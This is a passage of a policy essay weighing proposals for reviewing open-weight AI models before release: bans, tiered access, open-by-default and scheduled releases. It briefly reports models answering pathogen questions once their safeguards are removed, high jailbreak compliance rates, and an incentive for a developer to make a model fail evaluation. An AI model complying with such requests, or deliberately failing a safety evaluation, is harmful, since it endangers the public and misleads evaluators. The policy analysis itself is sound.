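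In one of MacCarthy's own examples, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The answer may have been useless or dangerously accurate. A reviewer with the right specialists could find out which before the developer published the weights.

MacCarthy also rejects the claim that a ban would be unenforceable. He compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which reduce harm even though people break them. The comparison to abuse material is closer because those images, like model weights, are files that anyone can copy. An American ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so most businesses would stop using the model, but an intelligence service with its own servers could keep using it.

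MacCarthy proposes making safety review a condition of foreign models' access to the American market, and cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. The market condition would give foreign developers a reason to submit a model before release, which a ban after release does not. The incentive may still be too weak, since the threat of sanctions did not delay K3, and developers that earn nothing in the United States have less to lose than Moonshot.

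### Tiers of openness

A reviewer could set conditions on a release as well as allow or forbid it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights perhaps going only to verified users for approved purposes. They object that release decisions now rest entirely on developers' own judgement. Even OpenAI's careful decision on gpt-oss relied on an internal framework and a comparison with other models that keep changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The same researchers complain in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which a common standard would reduce.

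Özcan and colleagues also argue to people who value openness that a single disaster involving an open-weight model could turn the public against all of them, so a review that prevented it could protect the rest. They want release decisions to depend on current conditions as well as the model. For instance, if laboratories that make DNA to order screened requests better, a model with some knowledge of pathogens might become safe enough to publish. A regulator could widen access to a model gradually as defences improved, though it could never move a published model back to a stricter tier.

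Toh and Jain describe a three-tier system of this kind. The first tier covers limited models for education, which can have open weights and anonymous users. The second covers models for research and business, with registration and monitoring that increase with the model's abilities. The third covers the most capable models, whose weights nobody may publish. A model's tier depends on its abilities, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and on how serious mistakes would be in its intended field. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest applies.

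Downloaded models are hard to rate because users can change them. Toh and Jain rate independence from 0, for a model that only answers questions, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start other AI agents. But a user can connect a model rated 0 to software that lets it act for hours without supervision, so a reviewer would have to rate what people could build with the weights. Under the proposal, a regulator could also provisionally move a model up a tier if someone showed that its safeguards could be removed. Since nearly all open-weight models have removable safeguards, a strict regulator could close many that pose little danger.

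Toh and Jain want an independent body to assign the tiers, because developers' own assessments are quick but unverified, and legislators are slow and tend to use crude thresholds. Some companies have already started releasing models in stages. SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab has published a plan for moving from a monitored API to open weights as the evidence allows. The plan is useful, but the company still judges its own evidence.

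### Open release unless evidence justifies a restriction

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if evidence makes them reasonably confident that it poses an unacceptable risk they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way. The commentary also argues that society does not restrict speech or electricity because of speculative harms, and that AI may become just as essential.

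The commentary argues that safeguards in the model are only one form of protection, since banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. It warns that if governments keep open models behind the best closed ones, every business and public agency will have to rent its most important tool from a few firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". Microsoft's open letter argues that dependence on a few dominant providers is also a safety risk, because a fault or break-in at one of them could affect many people at once.

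These are serious drawbacks, and a reviewer that considered only a model's dangers would miss them. The demand for confident evidence is harder to defend. In the invented example, the model has only a 10% chance of being harmful, so nobody could confidently call it dangerous, yet waiting is worth more than twice as much as publishing. A review is meant to get the missing evidence while the developer can still use it.

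Some of the commentary's evidence is also out of date. It claimed in August 2025 that the best models offered attackers only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, K3 carried out a complete attack on a simulated company network, though only once.

The commentary is more moderate than its slogan suggests. It allows that, if necessary, leading developers could be required to get outside evaluations before release, share them with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and record the reasons for their decision. It argues that there are few good objections to this much transparency. MacCarthy would also let the government refuse a release. The two positions differ mainly on what should happen when the evaluation leaves real doubt.

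### Scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants more open releases and more testing. Leading American laboratories are asking Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. The institute proposes that any laboratory using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

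The institute argues that people will use open models in any case and that many now choose Chinese ones. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. The institute partly blames American companies, which release open models only occasionally, so other businesses can't plan around them. It also cites a 2025 test in which CAISI used common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's most secure model, which complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The institute concludes that a regular supply of tested American open-weight models would give businesses a safer choice.

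This is an attractive answer to foreign releases because it competes with them instead of trying to ban them. It would help a company that wants to keep strangers from misusing its chatbot, but an attacker could still use whichever model is most dangerous.

The institute says the models must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property, and it admits that there may be little room to meet all three conditions at once. If the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, an American laboratory would have to publish a model within roughly four months of reaching the frontier for it to stay ahead of other open models. A 60-day review would take half of that time.

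A fixed schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. If a laboratory lost its legal protection whenever a model failed, it would push hard for a pass. If laboratories kept their protection after a failure, one that did not want to publish its weights might want its model to fail. The evaluators would have to be independent enough to resist both pressures, and the deadline would have to move when a model turned out to be dangerous.

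### Who might capture a review

Supporters of open release worry that closed-model companies would shape a review to suit themselves. The AI Frontiers commentary says OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licences and export controls on leading models. It also says the vague standards developers must follow are mostly based on the practices of closed companies. For example, Anthropic could easily meet a rule requiring developers to monitor their users, but a company that only publishes weights could not. Large companies can also afford lawyers and testing staff that a small open developer cannot.

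Commercial influence can also narrow public review. According to MacCarthy, the Trump administration's review apparently excludes open-weight models partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia. Leaving the decision to developers does not keep commercial interests out either, since the developer has the largest commercial interest in the release.

A legislature could reduce the danger by applying the same tests for dangerous capabilities to open and closed models, exempting models far below the dangerous level, and paying for the tests itself. It could also require the reviewer to publish its standards and give reasons that a developer can challenge in court. These protections are much harder to provide when a security agency reviews models in secret. A small company that suspected a competitor had influenced the NSA's refusal to approve its model might never see the evidence needed to prove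 it.
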